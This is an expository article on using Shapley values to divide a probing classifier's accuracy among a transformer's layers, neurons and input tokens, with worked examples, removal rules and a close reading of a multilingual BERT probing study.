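# Using Shapley values to attribute probing performance to model components and input features

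## What a probe measures and what a Shapley value is

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal activations carry. A researcher runs a trained network on many inputs, records the activations, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to use them to predict a property of each input, such as the tense of a verb. If the probe does well on inputs outside its training set, the activations hold enough information to recover the property. The probe gives one score for all the activations together, which doesn't show which input words or parts of the network made that score possible. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, is a rule for dividing the value a group produces together among its members, and researchers have used it to divide a probe's score.

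### From a transformer to a probe's score

The probed networks are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector whose entries are called hidden dimensions. A stack of layers updates these vectors in sequence. Inside each layer, several attention heads carry information between the tokens' vectors, and each head weights the other tokens differently. The base version of BERT, a widely studied language model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 768 hidden dimensions. By the upper layers, the vector for "read" in "I read your letter yesterday" can depend on "yesterday", so a probe on that vector may recover the tense even though the spelling of "read" does not show it.

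In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) built 247 probing tasks of this kind in 42 languages. They froze mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, and took the vectors of the target word's first or last piece (nearly always the last) from the embedding layer and all 12 layers above it. They fed a weighted sum of these 13 vectors into a classifier with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons. Training adjusted only the classifier and the 13 weights, about 40,000 parameters compared with 178 million in mBERT. Each task had 2,000 training sentences and 200 test sentences, and the probes averaged 90.4% test accuracy.

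*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) uses *f* for a network that turns an input *x* into activations *f<sub>l</sub>(x)* at layer *l*, and *g* for a probe that maps those activations to a predicted property. The probe's score depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe and the probing dataset, so a claim about the network alone has to separate its effect from those of the other three.

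### Why accuracy alone is ambiguous

A probe's score, such as the 87.8 in Belinkov's example, can only be interpreted against a baseline. The simplest baseline is a classifier that always picks the most common label, which reaches 41.0% on the tasks of Acs and colleagues. A stricter one trains the same kind of probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. With mBERT fully randomised, the probes still reached 67.0%. With the pre-trained embeddings kept and only the layers above them randomised, they reached 73.5%. So even the probes on the fully random network gain more than half of the 49 points that separate the real probe from the majority baseline. Random layers still pass on the identity of the word, and a probe can predict much of the morphology from that.

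The probe can also learn the task by itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes, as an example, a probe that learns to output "verb" whenever it recognises the vector of "walk". Its accuracy would be high even if the vector contained no information about the role of "walk" in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, an older recurrent language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random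 ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

The choice of score can reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, so a probe there can rely on it more. Dividing credit among layers therefore requires choosing which score to divide.

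*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), by Pimentel and colleagues, accepts the need for controls but objects to how control tasks are constructed. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either, so the control may be easier than language and unlike it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's own figures show that control accuracy also varies with the representation. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy shows that the same linear probe scored 75.7% on the control task with an untrained network, 71.2% with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to show that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property, which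 seems a little too strong given this variation.

Belinkov adds that the method suits properties of single words and that how to extend it to whole sentences is less clear. Recent work adapts the control to whatever shortcut is available. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions than from late ones, so a probe could score well by recovering position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, exceeds this control's by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Even a well-controlled score shows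 only that a probe can recover the property, not that the network uses it.

### The Shapley value

A cooperative game has a set *N* of *n* players and a payoff *v(S)* for every coalition *S* of them. For a probe, the players might be tokens, neurons, attention heads or layers, and *v(S)* might be the accuracy when only the parts in *S* are present. The researcher chooses the players, the payoff and what replaces a missing part. Because guessing alone gives an accuracy above zero, it is convenient to subtract the chance score from every payoff. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) notes that, for any payoff, subtracting the value of the empty coalition leaves every marginal contribution unchanged.

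Now let the players join one at a time in some order *R*, and credit each with the change in payoff at the moment it joins. The Shapley value of player *i* is its average credit over all *n*! orders:

$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(P_i^R\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^R)\right]$$

Here $P_i^R$ is the set of players ahead of *i* in the order *R*. Many orders put the same set ahead of *i*, and grouping them gives an equivalent sum over coalitions:

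$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

The weights follow from the random order. Player *i* is equally likely to come in any of the *n* places, which gives the factor 1/*n*. Given its place, every set of the right size is equally likely to come before it, which accounts for the binomial coefficient.

Four axioms single this rule out:

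- **Efficiency.** The values of all players add up to the payoff of the full coalition minus that of the empty one. For a probe, they divide the whole of its accuracy above chance.
- **Symmetry.** Two players that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them receive equal values.
- **Null player.** A player that never changes the payoff receives zero. This covers changes in both directions: a layer that only adds noise may lower the probe's accuracy, and its value can then be negative.
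- **Additivity.** If one adds two payoffs together, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of its values in the two. Together with rescaling, this means that the Shapley value of an average accuracy is the average of the values for the single test examples.

Shapley's theorem, restated in the survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), is that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms: efficiency, symmetry, null player and additivity. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists three axioms because its version of efficiency also covers null players. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) treats symmetry, null player and additivity as enough for uniqueness and mentions efficiency as a further property. Those three are not enough, because doubling every Shapley value gives a different rule that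 still satisfies them.

The four axioms are enough to determine every player's share. Take a payoff of *c* points that appears exactly when every member of some group *T* is present. Players outside *T* are null and get nothing. The members of *T* are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and by efficiency these add up to *c*. Each member therefore gets *c* divided by the size of *T*. Any payoff is a sum of such pieces, some of them negative, and by additivity a player's total share is the sum of its shares of the pieces. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine the value of a particular game even if they are applied only to games built by adding and subtracting its own subgames. A researcher with a single probe therefore does not have to decide how to divide the payoffs of unrelated games.

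The Shapley axioms determine a unique set of values only for a given payoff. They do not determine whether that payoff should be accuracy or selectivity, and the two choices may rank the layers differently.

### Three layers worked through

Suppose a researcher uses probes to predict which of two equally common labels applies, so chance accuracy is 50%. The researcher trains a separate probe on each combination of three layers, A, B and C. Accuracy is 80% with A alone, B alone, or A and B together. It is 50% with C alone. It is 90% with A and C, B and C, or all three. Measured as accuracy above chance, the payoff for all three layers is 40 percentage points.

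Such numbers could arise if A and B carry the same cue, which points to the wrong label in a fifth of the sentences, and C carries a flag that marks half of those misleading cases. The flag carries no information about the label, so C alone is useless, but a probe that also has the cue can reverse its answer when the flag is set.

Each row below gives the points that each layer adds when the layers join in the order shown.

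| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **16.7** | **16.7** | **6.7** |

The averages sum to 40, apart from rounding. The subset formula gives the same result. For C, the terms are 1/3 × 0 for joining nobody, 1/6 × 10 for joining A, 1/6 × 10 for joining B, and 1/3 × 10 for joining both, which sum to 6.7.

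Two simpler measures are common. Leave-one-out takes away one layer and records the loss. Single-layer probing trains a probe on each layer separately.

| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 16.7 | 16.7 | 6.7 | 40 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Single-layer probing | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |

The disagreement over A and B comes from redundancy. Both layers supply the same cue, so removing one doesn't change the probe's performance, and leave-one-out gives both zero even though the probe falls to chance without the pair. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make the same point about two representations that play an identical role when only one is necessary. Single-layer probing instead counts the shared cue twice. The disagreement over C comes from complementarity. C adds nothing alone but 10 points when combined with A or B, so single-layer probing gives it zero, while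 leave-one-out gives credit only to C.

The pieces from the uniqueness argument quantify both effects. A and B are each worth 30 alone. The piece for A and B together is −30, because the second copy of the cue adds nothing. The pieces for A with C and for B with C are 10 each. The piece for all three is −10, because C's flag adds its 10 points only once, even when both copies of the cue are present. Splitting each piece equally among its members gives A a value of 30 − 15 + 5 − 3.3 = 16.7 and C a value of 5 + 5 − 3.3 = 6.7.

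Leave-one-out and single-layer probing both satisfy symmetry, null player and additivity, but not efficiency, so their scores can sum to far more or less than the total payoff. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a game whose payoff is 1 when everyone is present and 0 otherwise. Removing any player reduces the payoff to 0, so leave-one-out credits each player with the full payoff. Scoring each player alone, as single-layer probing does, would give everyone 0, while the Shapley value gives each player an equal share.

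Leave-one-out values equal Shapley values when each player adds a fixed amount regardless of which others are present, because all of a player's marginal contributions are then the same. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore overstate the difference when they claim that leave-one-out values cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. Redundancy and complementarity between players make the two measures differ, and one should expect both in a network where each layer builds on the one below.

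Only a probe on both layers together can show whether two layers with equal probe scores are redundant or complementary. In the example, layers A and B each score 80%, and they are redundant because a probe on both also scores 80%. If that probe had scored 95%, the layers would have been complementary, even with the same separate scores. BlueDot, which offers courses on AI, overlooks this in its introduction to probes when it reasons that the last three layers of a ten-layer image classifier are redundant if a probe on layer 7 does as well as one on layer 10.

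Efficiency guarantees what the Shapley values of all players sum to, but not what the values of a smaller group sum to. Acs and colleagues write that when players *i* and *j* enter a coalition, its payoff rises by exactly the sum of their two Shapley values. This holds when players do not interact, but not in general. The values of A and B sum to 33.3, but the pair adds 30 points to the empty coalition and 40 to C. The values of A and C sum to 23.3, but the pair adds 40 points to the empty coalition and only 10 to B.

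To measure the worth of a group, a researcher can treat it as a single player whose members enter and leave together, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest. This creates a new game, so the researcher has to recalculate the Shapley values. If A and B are merged, the merged player adds 30 points when it joins first and 40 when it joins after C, so its value is the average, 35, and the value of C drops from 6.7 to 5.

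## Choosing the players, the payoff and the way to remove a player

Calculating the Shapley value of layer 7 requires three choices: which parts of the network are the players, what the payoff measures, and what stands in for a player outside the coalition. In the three-layer example, the players were whole layers, the payoff was accuracy above chance, and the researcher removed a layer by training a new probe without it. Other choices could have given different values for the same network. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing explanation methods in terms of how they remove inputs, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the results. The Shapley value is a way of summarising the results, so a researcher who uses it still has to choose how to remove inputs and which behaviour to measure.

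### Attributing an output or a performance

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which divides a model's output on a single example among its inputs. For a probe, the payoff *v(S)* is the expected output given only the activations in *S*. The activations' SHAP values add up to the difference between the probe's output on this example and its average output. The calculation does not use the correct label, so an activation that pushes the probe towards a wrong answer can receive as large a value as one that pushes it towards the right answer.

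To divide a probe's performance, the payoff has to include the labels. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, did this with a method called SAGE. For a probe *g* reading activations *h*, with label *Y* and a loss function $\ell$ that penalises bad predictions, the SAGE payoff is

$$v_g(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(g_\varnothing,Y)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(g_S(h_S),Y)\right]$$

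Here $g_S(h_S)$ is the probe's expected output given only the activations in *S*, and $g_\varnothing$ is its average output. The payoff is therefore how much the coalition reduces the loss over the whole dataset. By additivity, SAGE values equal the average of the Shapley values for the loss on each example. Averaging SHAP values for the output gives a different result, which is zero for a linear probe because positive and negative contributions cancel. Averaging their magnitudes avoids the cancellation, but measures how far a player moves the output regardless of whether that reduces the loss.

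Shapley values were used to divide a model's performance before SHAP existed. Lipovetsky and Conklin's Shapley Net Effects, from 2001, fits a linear regression to every subset of the input features and divides the full regression's predictive power among those features. With squared error as the loss, the reduction in loss as a share of the label's variance is R-squared. A method's name does not always show which payoff a study used. For example, Lundberg and Lee describe "Shapley regression values" as differences between predictions on one input.

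A small example shows how much the two kinds of attribution can differ. Suppose a probe reads two hidden dimensions. The first is +3 for the first label and −3 for the second. The other dimension is +1 or −1 at random, regardless of the label. The probe's score is the first dimension plus twice the second, and it chooses the first label when the score is positive. The noisy dimension has the larger weight, perhaps because the probe fitted a chance correlation in a small training set. The possible scores are 5 and 1 for the first label and −1 and −5 for the second, so the probe is always right.

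Removing a dimension replaces it with its mean, which is zero for both dimensions, and the probe guesses when the score is zero. The last row of the table uses log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. In that row, the score is the log-odds of the first label.

| Payoff | Informative dimension | Noisy dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Score on one example | +3 or −3 | +2 or −2 |
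| Accuracy, in percentage points | 50 | 0 |
| Reduction in log loss, in nats | 0.81 | −0.27 |

The noisy dimension accounts for two fifths of the change in the score on every example but none of the accuracy. Its Shapley value for log loss is negative because it greatly lowers the probe's confidence in half of its correct answers and only slightly raises it in the other half.

In trained networks, too, weight can be a poor guide to usefulness. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and calculated each hidden neuron's Shapley value for accuracy. In networks with about 50 hidden neurons trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), a neuron's average absolute weight had almost no correlation with its Shapley value. With regularisation, especially a penalty on absolute weights, the correlation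 was high at every network size. Weight may therefore be a reasonable guide to contribution in a regularised probe, but a researcher would need to check this for each probe.

### Accuracy, log loss or selectivity

Accuracy is a convenient payoff because probing studies already report it and readers know what a percentage point means. But it changes only when a prediction changes. If a player raises the probability of the correct label from 10% to 45% and another label stays ahead, the player gets no credit. Accuracy also changes in steps. With the 200 test sentences that Acs and colleagues used for each task, one changed answer changes accuracy by half a percentage point.

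Log loss reflects such gradual changes. With log loss, if the probe is the best possible predictor and removal is conditional, the SAGE payoff equals the mutual information between the label and the activations in *S*, which is how much knowing those activations reduces uncertainty about the label. A player's Shapley value is then a weighted average of the information it adds to different coalitions and can't be negative. The value of −0.27 in the example is possible because that probe puts weight on noise and so isn't optimal.

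There can be a gain to divide among the players when the payoff is based on accuracy but none when it is based on log loss. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of vision-language models, trained linear probes to predict the correct answer letter from hidden states, with chance at 25%. For one model variant, the probe reached 66.0% accuracy, but its log loss on held-out questions was 1.307, slightly worse than the 1.267 from always predicting the overall letter frequencies. The payoff for all players together is therefore 41 percentage points if measured as accuracy above chance, but −0.04 if measured as the reduction in log loss from that baseline.

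The cause must be the probe's confidence in its answers. A probe that was right 66% of the time and always gave its chosen letter a probability of 66%, splitting the rest evenly among the other letters, would have a log loss of about 1.01. Log loss depends on both the information in the activations and the probe's calibration, so a researcher who wants to divide only that information among the players should calibrate the probe first.

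Using selectivity as the payoff would address the worry that a probe has memorised words. Because Shapley values are additive across payoffs, a player's value for selectivity is its value for real accuracy minus its value for control accuracy. The researcher needs two payoffs for every coalition, one from a probe trained on the real labels and one from a probe trained on the control labels.

No published study seems to have divided selectivity in this way. Acs and colleagues divided accuracy, and *Cosine Misleads* reports selectivity only for whole probes. The values would also be hard to interpret. If adding a layer raises real accuracy by 3 points and control accuracy by 8, its marginal contribution to selectivity is −5. The layer is penalised for carrying word identity even though it made the real task easier. Control accuracy also depends on the representation, and in *Probing via Prompting*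 the paper's own probe had the lowest selectivity, the opposite of what its other experiments had shown. A negative value might therefore reflect what a layer contains rather than what the probe memorised.

### Which parts count as players

A researcher can treat either word pieces or whole words as players, and the choice changes the values. Suppose a sentence has two words, one made of three pieces and the other of one, and the payoff is 40 points if all four pieces are present and zero otherwise. With pieces as players, each piece receives 10 points by symmetry, so the three-piece word receives 30 in total and the one-piece word receives 10. With words as players, each word receives 20. The values are the same if the payoff is instead 40 points whenever at least one piece is present.

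The choice of players matters when comparing models. In the probing sentences that Acs and colleagues collected, mBERT splits the target words into 3.1 pieces on average and XLM-RoBERTa, another multilingual model, into 2.6. If each piece were a player, the target words' total credit could differ between the two models just because they split words differently. Treating each word as one player removes that difference. Similarly, the value of a layer treated as one player generally differs from the sum of the values of its 768 dimensions treated as separate players.

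Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, measured the effect of grouping on a related problem. He asked language models to choose between two flights and divided the log-odds of the answer among the words of the prompt. For one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, prices and travel times accounted for a median of 19.1% of the credit, by magnitude, when each word was a separate player. Their share rose when he grouped words into larger players. He gives two reasons for this. A price grouped with its neighbours is also credited with their contributions, and positive and negative contributions cancel inside a large player. This cancellation affects any summary that adds up magnitudes, including a ranking of layers by the absolute Shapley values of their neurons.

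Players also differ in their position relative to the probe, and some are inputs that the probe reads directly. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained a linear probe to predict the sentiment of film reviews from 32,768 SAE features at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, and divided the probe's log-odds among the features. To calculate such a payoff, one stores the activations once and changes only the probe's inputs, without running the network again.

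Other players are inside the network or at the network's input, and removing them changes the vector that the probe receives. In "I read your letter yesterday", the probes of Acs and colleagues receive only the vector of "read". Masking "yesterday" changes that vector, and the probe's accuracy may fall. Dixit and colleagues also removed players inside a network, by switching off neurons, but they used no probe, and their payoff was the network's own accuracy.

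A layer can be a player either as an input to the probe or as a component of the model. Suppose the probe reads layers A, B and C. Deleting A's vector from the probe's input leaves B and C unchanged, so A receives credit only for what the probe reads from it. Ablating A during the forward pass also changes B and C, because they build on it, so A also receives credit for what it passes on. Under this second method, even a layer that the probe does not read can receive credit. The two methods define different payoffs, so a report that gives "the value of layer A" should specify where the layer was removed.

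### What replaces a removed player

A probe with 768 inputs can't run on only 500 of them, so the researcher must either train a new probe or supply values for the missing 268. The table lists the common removal rules and the conditions under which each one measures how well the probe could do with the remaining players.

| Removal rule | What fills the gap | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | A special symbol in the text | The network treats the symbol as a missing word |
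| Zero | The number 0 | Zero is an uninformative value for this player |
| Mean | The player's average over a dataset | Players are independent and the probe's output is linear in them |
| Interventional | Values drawn independently of the remaining inputs | Players are independent |
| Conditional | Values drawn from their distribution given the remaining inputs | The researcher can estimate that distribution |

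Lundberg and Lee connect the last three rules through two assumptions. SHAP starts with conditional removal, which uses the probe's expected output given the remaining inputs. If the inputs are independent, one can draw the missing values from the dataset without regard to the remaining inputs. If the probe's output is also linear in the inputs, averaging over those draws gives the same result as inserting the mean once. Hidden dimensions are rarely independent, and accuracy and log loss are not linear in them, so the three rules will usually give different payoffs.

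Zero is a reasonable filler for an SAE feature because the feature is inactive on most inputs. It is less suitable for a hidden dimension whose values cluster far from zero. The mean can be just as artificial, as in the two-dimension example, where the informative dimension was always +3 or −3 and never took its mean value of zero.

Covert and colleagues argue for conditional removal in *Explaining by Removing*. They prove that it is the only way to extend a model to subsets of its inputs that obeys the rules of probability for the actual data distribution. Other removal methods can obey those rules for an artificial distribution. Replacing inputs with zeros, for example, does so for a distribution in which the missing inputs are always zero. They also don't count some procedures as removal, such as blurring part of an image, because the result still depends on the original pixels. By the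 same argument, adding a little noise to a neuron would not remove it.

As Covert and colleagues acknowledge, conditional removal can make an input appear important even if the model never uses it. Suppose a probe reads only dimension 1, and dimension 2 is closely correlated with it. When dimension 1 is absent, conditional removal reconstructs it from dimension 2, so dimension 2 receives credit. Interventional removal gives dimension 2 zero credit. The choice between them depends on whether the question is what information the activations carry, which suits conditional removal, or which inputs the probe's calculation depends on, which suits interventional removal.

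Because the conditional distribution is hard to estimate, published methods often define one removal rule and compute another, so the label "SHAP" or "SAGE" does not identify the rule used. *iSAGE* (2023) points out that SAGE values are defined with conditional removal, but the SAGE algorithm samples as if the inputs were independent. The SAGE paper says that this sampling makes the values reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in each input less. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, writes the SAGE payoff with sampled replacements from the start. KernelSHAP, a widely used implementation of SHAP, also uses interventional removal by default.

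How much the filler matters can depend on the conclusion being drawn. When Mohammadi replaced his placeholder with an empty string or random tokens, or measured the answer as a probability or its logarithm instead of log-odds, the share of credit for prices and travel times stayed between 16.4% and 24.6%. His qualitative conclusion, that most of the credit goes to other words, holds under all of these choices, but a ranking of two layers with similar values might change.

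### Inputs unlike any seen in training

Removal often produces inputs unlike any that the network or the probe was trained on. For example, nine of a sentence's ten words may be mask tokens, or interventional removal may set two activations to opposite values when they are always equal in real text. Shapley values depend heavily on such cases because a player is equally likely to join at any position in the order, so about half of the weight in its average falls on coalitions with fewer than half of the players present.

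*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains this problem with a simple example. Someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. Every comparison therefore uses the model's prediction for a lone mask token. Because that token never appeared in the sentiment training, the data did not determine the prediction. It depends largely on the random initial weights and other training settings, and so does the measured importance of every word.

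Hase and colleagues' objection differs from an earlier one by Hooker and colleagues, who said that after such a replacement one can't tell whether performance fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues reply that, for one trained model, the replacement clearly caused the fall. But the size of the fall depends on accidents of training, which people don't expect. This suggests training the probe with several random seeds and checking whether the attributions agree.

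Hase and colleagues propose solving this problem by training the model on inputs with parts removed. For each training example, they added a copy in which only 5% to 50% of the tokens remained. Across six text classification datasets, this lowered test accuracy by 0.7 points on average but made the models much more robust to removal. They also compared five ways of removing tokens, such as deleting them, replacing them with a mask token or editing the attention mask so that other positions don't attend to them. Some methods produced less unfamiliar inputs than others, but choosing a better method helped far less than changing the training.

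A probing study can apply only part of this remedy, because the network is frozen. It can train the probe on activations from masked sentences, as Acs and colleagues did when they masked both the training and the test sentences. The probe is then fitted to masked input, but the network still has to process sentences with far more masked words than was usual in its pre-training, and a fall in accuracy may partly reflect that. The difficulty is smaller for players that are direct inputs to the probe, since the network never processes the altered activations.

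### Fixed and retrained probes

The remaining choice is whether to test one probe on all coalitions or train a new one for each. The SAGE paper distinguishes the two payoffs. The payoff given earlier, $v_g(S)$, describes the predictive power that one particular model *g* draws from *S*. What Covert and colleagues call universal predictive power allows the best possible model for each coalition:

$$v(S)=\min_{c}\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(c,Y)\right]-\min_{g}\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(g(h_S),Y)\right]$$

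The first term is the loss of the best constant prediction *c*, and the second is the loss of the best model that uses only the activations in *S*. Using a fixed probe therefore measures what that probe relies on, while retraining probes approximates the information a new probe could extract from a coalition.

Two duplicate inputs show the difference most clearly. Let dimensions 1 and 2 always have the same value, +1 for one label and −1 for the other. A probe trained on both reaches 100% accuracy, 50 points above chance. Suppose training happened to put all the weight on dimension 1.

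| Payoff in points above chance | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe, mean replacement | 50 | 0 |
| Fixed probe, conditional removal | 25 | 25 |
| Retrained probes | 25 | 25 |

With mean replacement, the fixed probe fails whenever dimension 1 is missing and is unaffected when dimension 2 is missing. A retrained probe does equally well with either dimension, so the two share the credit. Conditional removal gives the same result as retraining because it fills in dimension 1 from its copy. *Explaining by Removing* shows more generally that if every retrained model is optimal, retraining is equivalent to conditional removal from the optimal full model.

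The values in the first row depend on how training happened to divide the weight between the duplicates. A penalty on squared weights would have split it evenly, and the fixed probe would then also have given 25 points to each. A penalty on absolute weights, which Xie and Al-Moubayed used, is the same whether the weight is split evenly or placed entirely on one duplicate. With real activations, which are highly correlated but not identical, small differences in the training data can decide which dimension receives the weight. We therefore can't conclude from the 50 and the 0 that the network stores the property in dimension 1 and not in dimension 2.

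Retraining also avoids the need for a filler when the players are the probe's own inputs, since each new probe has fewer inputs. But it again raises the concern that probes may learn the task themselves, because every coalition has its own probe, which could memorise. Larger coalitions give the probe more weights to fit, so with little training data a useless extra input can lower test accuracy and receive a negative value. The number of probes doubles with each added player, so 12 layers require 4,096 probes, and training one for every coalition of 768 dimensions is infeasible. A compromise is to train a single probe with random subsets of its inputs missing. Covert and colleagues show that if this probe is optimal and the subsets do not depend on the data, it also reproduces conditional removal.

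Even with retrained probes, a player with a high value doesn't always belong in the best smaller set. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that the Shapley axioms do not guarantee a good selection. The three-layer example is another counterexample, because A and B have the highest values but A and C together have a higher payoff than A and B.

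## Attributing probe accuracy to input tokens

When a probe recovers the tense of "read" from its vector, the information may have come from the word itself or from its neighbours. Acs and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much each contributes. Each of their 247 tasks is to predict the case (the form that marks a noun's role in the sentence), gender, number or tense of a target word. They applied the probes described earlier to mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, and also trained a character LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the sentence one character at a time in both directions. The LSTM was not pre-trained, so it learned only from each task's 2,000 training sentences. Its accuracy averaged 85.0%, compared with 90.4% for the probes on mBERT and 91.8% for those on XLM-RoBERTa.

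### Nine positions as players

The sentences contain different words and range from 3 to 40 words long, so single words can't be players across a whole dataset. Acs and colleagues instead used nine positions relative to the target word: the target itself, each of the three words before it, each of the three words after it, everything further to the left, and everything further to the right. To remove a player, they replaced every word in that position with a mask token. Nine players form 512 coalitions, few enough that they could run all of them for each task and model instead of sampling.

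Each Shapley value in this game belongs to a position relative to the target word and averages over whatever fills that position. The position just before the target, for example, may hold an article in one sentence and a comma in the next. Some positions can also be empty. If the target is the second word, three of the four positions to its left have nothing to mask.

### The normalised payoff

Acs and colleagues put all tasks on one scale, describing the payoff as 0 for the empty coalition and 100 for all nine players together. With every word masked, accuracy is very close to that of always choosing the most common label, which averages 41.0%. The scale for XLM-RoBERTa therefore covers about 51 points of accuracy on average, so 1% of the payoff is about half a point, or one test sentence in 200. On a task where the probe gains only 25 points, one test sentence is 2% of the payoff, yet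 the task counts as much in the average as any other.

The printed formula does not match this description. Write $A_0$ for the accuracy with every word masked, $A_{\text{full}}$ for the accuracy on whole sentences, and $A_S$ for the accuracy that belongs to coalition *S*. The formula then amounts to

$$v(S)=100\left(1-\frac{A_S-A_0}{A_{\text{full}}-A_0}\right)$$

The formula works if *S* is the set of masked players. The payoff is then the percentage of the accuracy gain that masking *S* removes, from 0 when no players are masked to 100 when all are. If $A_S$ were instead the accuracy with the players in *S* left in place, the full coalition would wrongly get 0 and the empty one 100.

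Fortunately, the Shapley values are the same whether the payoff measures what a kept set achieves or what a masked set destroys. Let *u(S)* be the share of the gain that the probe achieves with only the players in *S* visible. The masked-set payoff is then $m(S)=100-u(N\setminus S)$. When player *i* joins the masked set *S*, the payoff changes by

$$m(S\cup\{i\})-m(S)=u(T\cup\{i\})-u(T),\qquad T=N\setminus(S\cup\{i\})$$

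Here *T* is the set of players still visible after *i* is masked, so the value lost by masking *i* equals the value *i* would add by joining *T*. As *S* ranges over all the coalitions without *i*, *T* takes each of those coalitions as its value once. *T* has *n* − 1 − |*S*| members, and the binomial coefficient in the Shapley formula is the same for |*S*| members as for *n* − 1 − |*S*|. Every marginal contribution therefore has the same weight in both sums. The equality also follows from the fact that the Shapley value averages over all orders, since masking players in one order is the reverse of adding them in the opposite order.

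Using the printed formula with kept sets would reverse the sign of every value. The published values add up to about +100, so Acs and colleagues did not calculate them that way.

### Retraining for each coalition

Acs and colleagues do not state whether they used one probe for all 512 coalitions in the Shapley calculation or trained a new one for each. The evidence strongly favours a new probe each time. They say that their masking experiments change the sentences at both training and test time. In *Morphology in the Age of Pre-trained Language Models*, a set of slides on her doctoral work, Ács (2024) writes of these experiments, "We retrain the probe on the perturbed sentence".

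The running statistics also suggest that each coalition had its own newly trained probe. The project comprised about 460,000 experiments, which trained for an average of 22 passes through the data. Three models, 247 tasks and 512 coalitions make 379,392 experiments, so most of the runs included in that average were Shapley runs. The accuracy with all tokens masked is also consistent with this, because a new probe trained only on mask tokens learns to choose the most common label, whereas a probe trained on whole sentences might predict any label for such an unfamiliar input.

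The Shapley values approximate how much information a new probe can extract when the network receives only some of the words. They don't show which words a probe trained on whole sentences relies on.

### How the credit divides

The table gives the average share of the payoff, in per cent, that each part of the sentence receives.

| Model | Left context | Target | Right context | Left divided by right |
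|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 24.3 | 58.9 | 16.7 | 1.46 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 27.0 | 54.4 | 18.6 | 1.45 |
| Character LSTM | 15.7 | 79.0 | 5.3 | 2.96 |

For XLM-RoBERTa, Acs and colleagues give the target's share as 54.9% in their text and 54.4% in their table. They also describe the left context as about 40% more relevant than the right, while the values in the table imply 45%, but both discrepancies are too small to matter.

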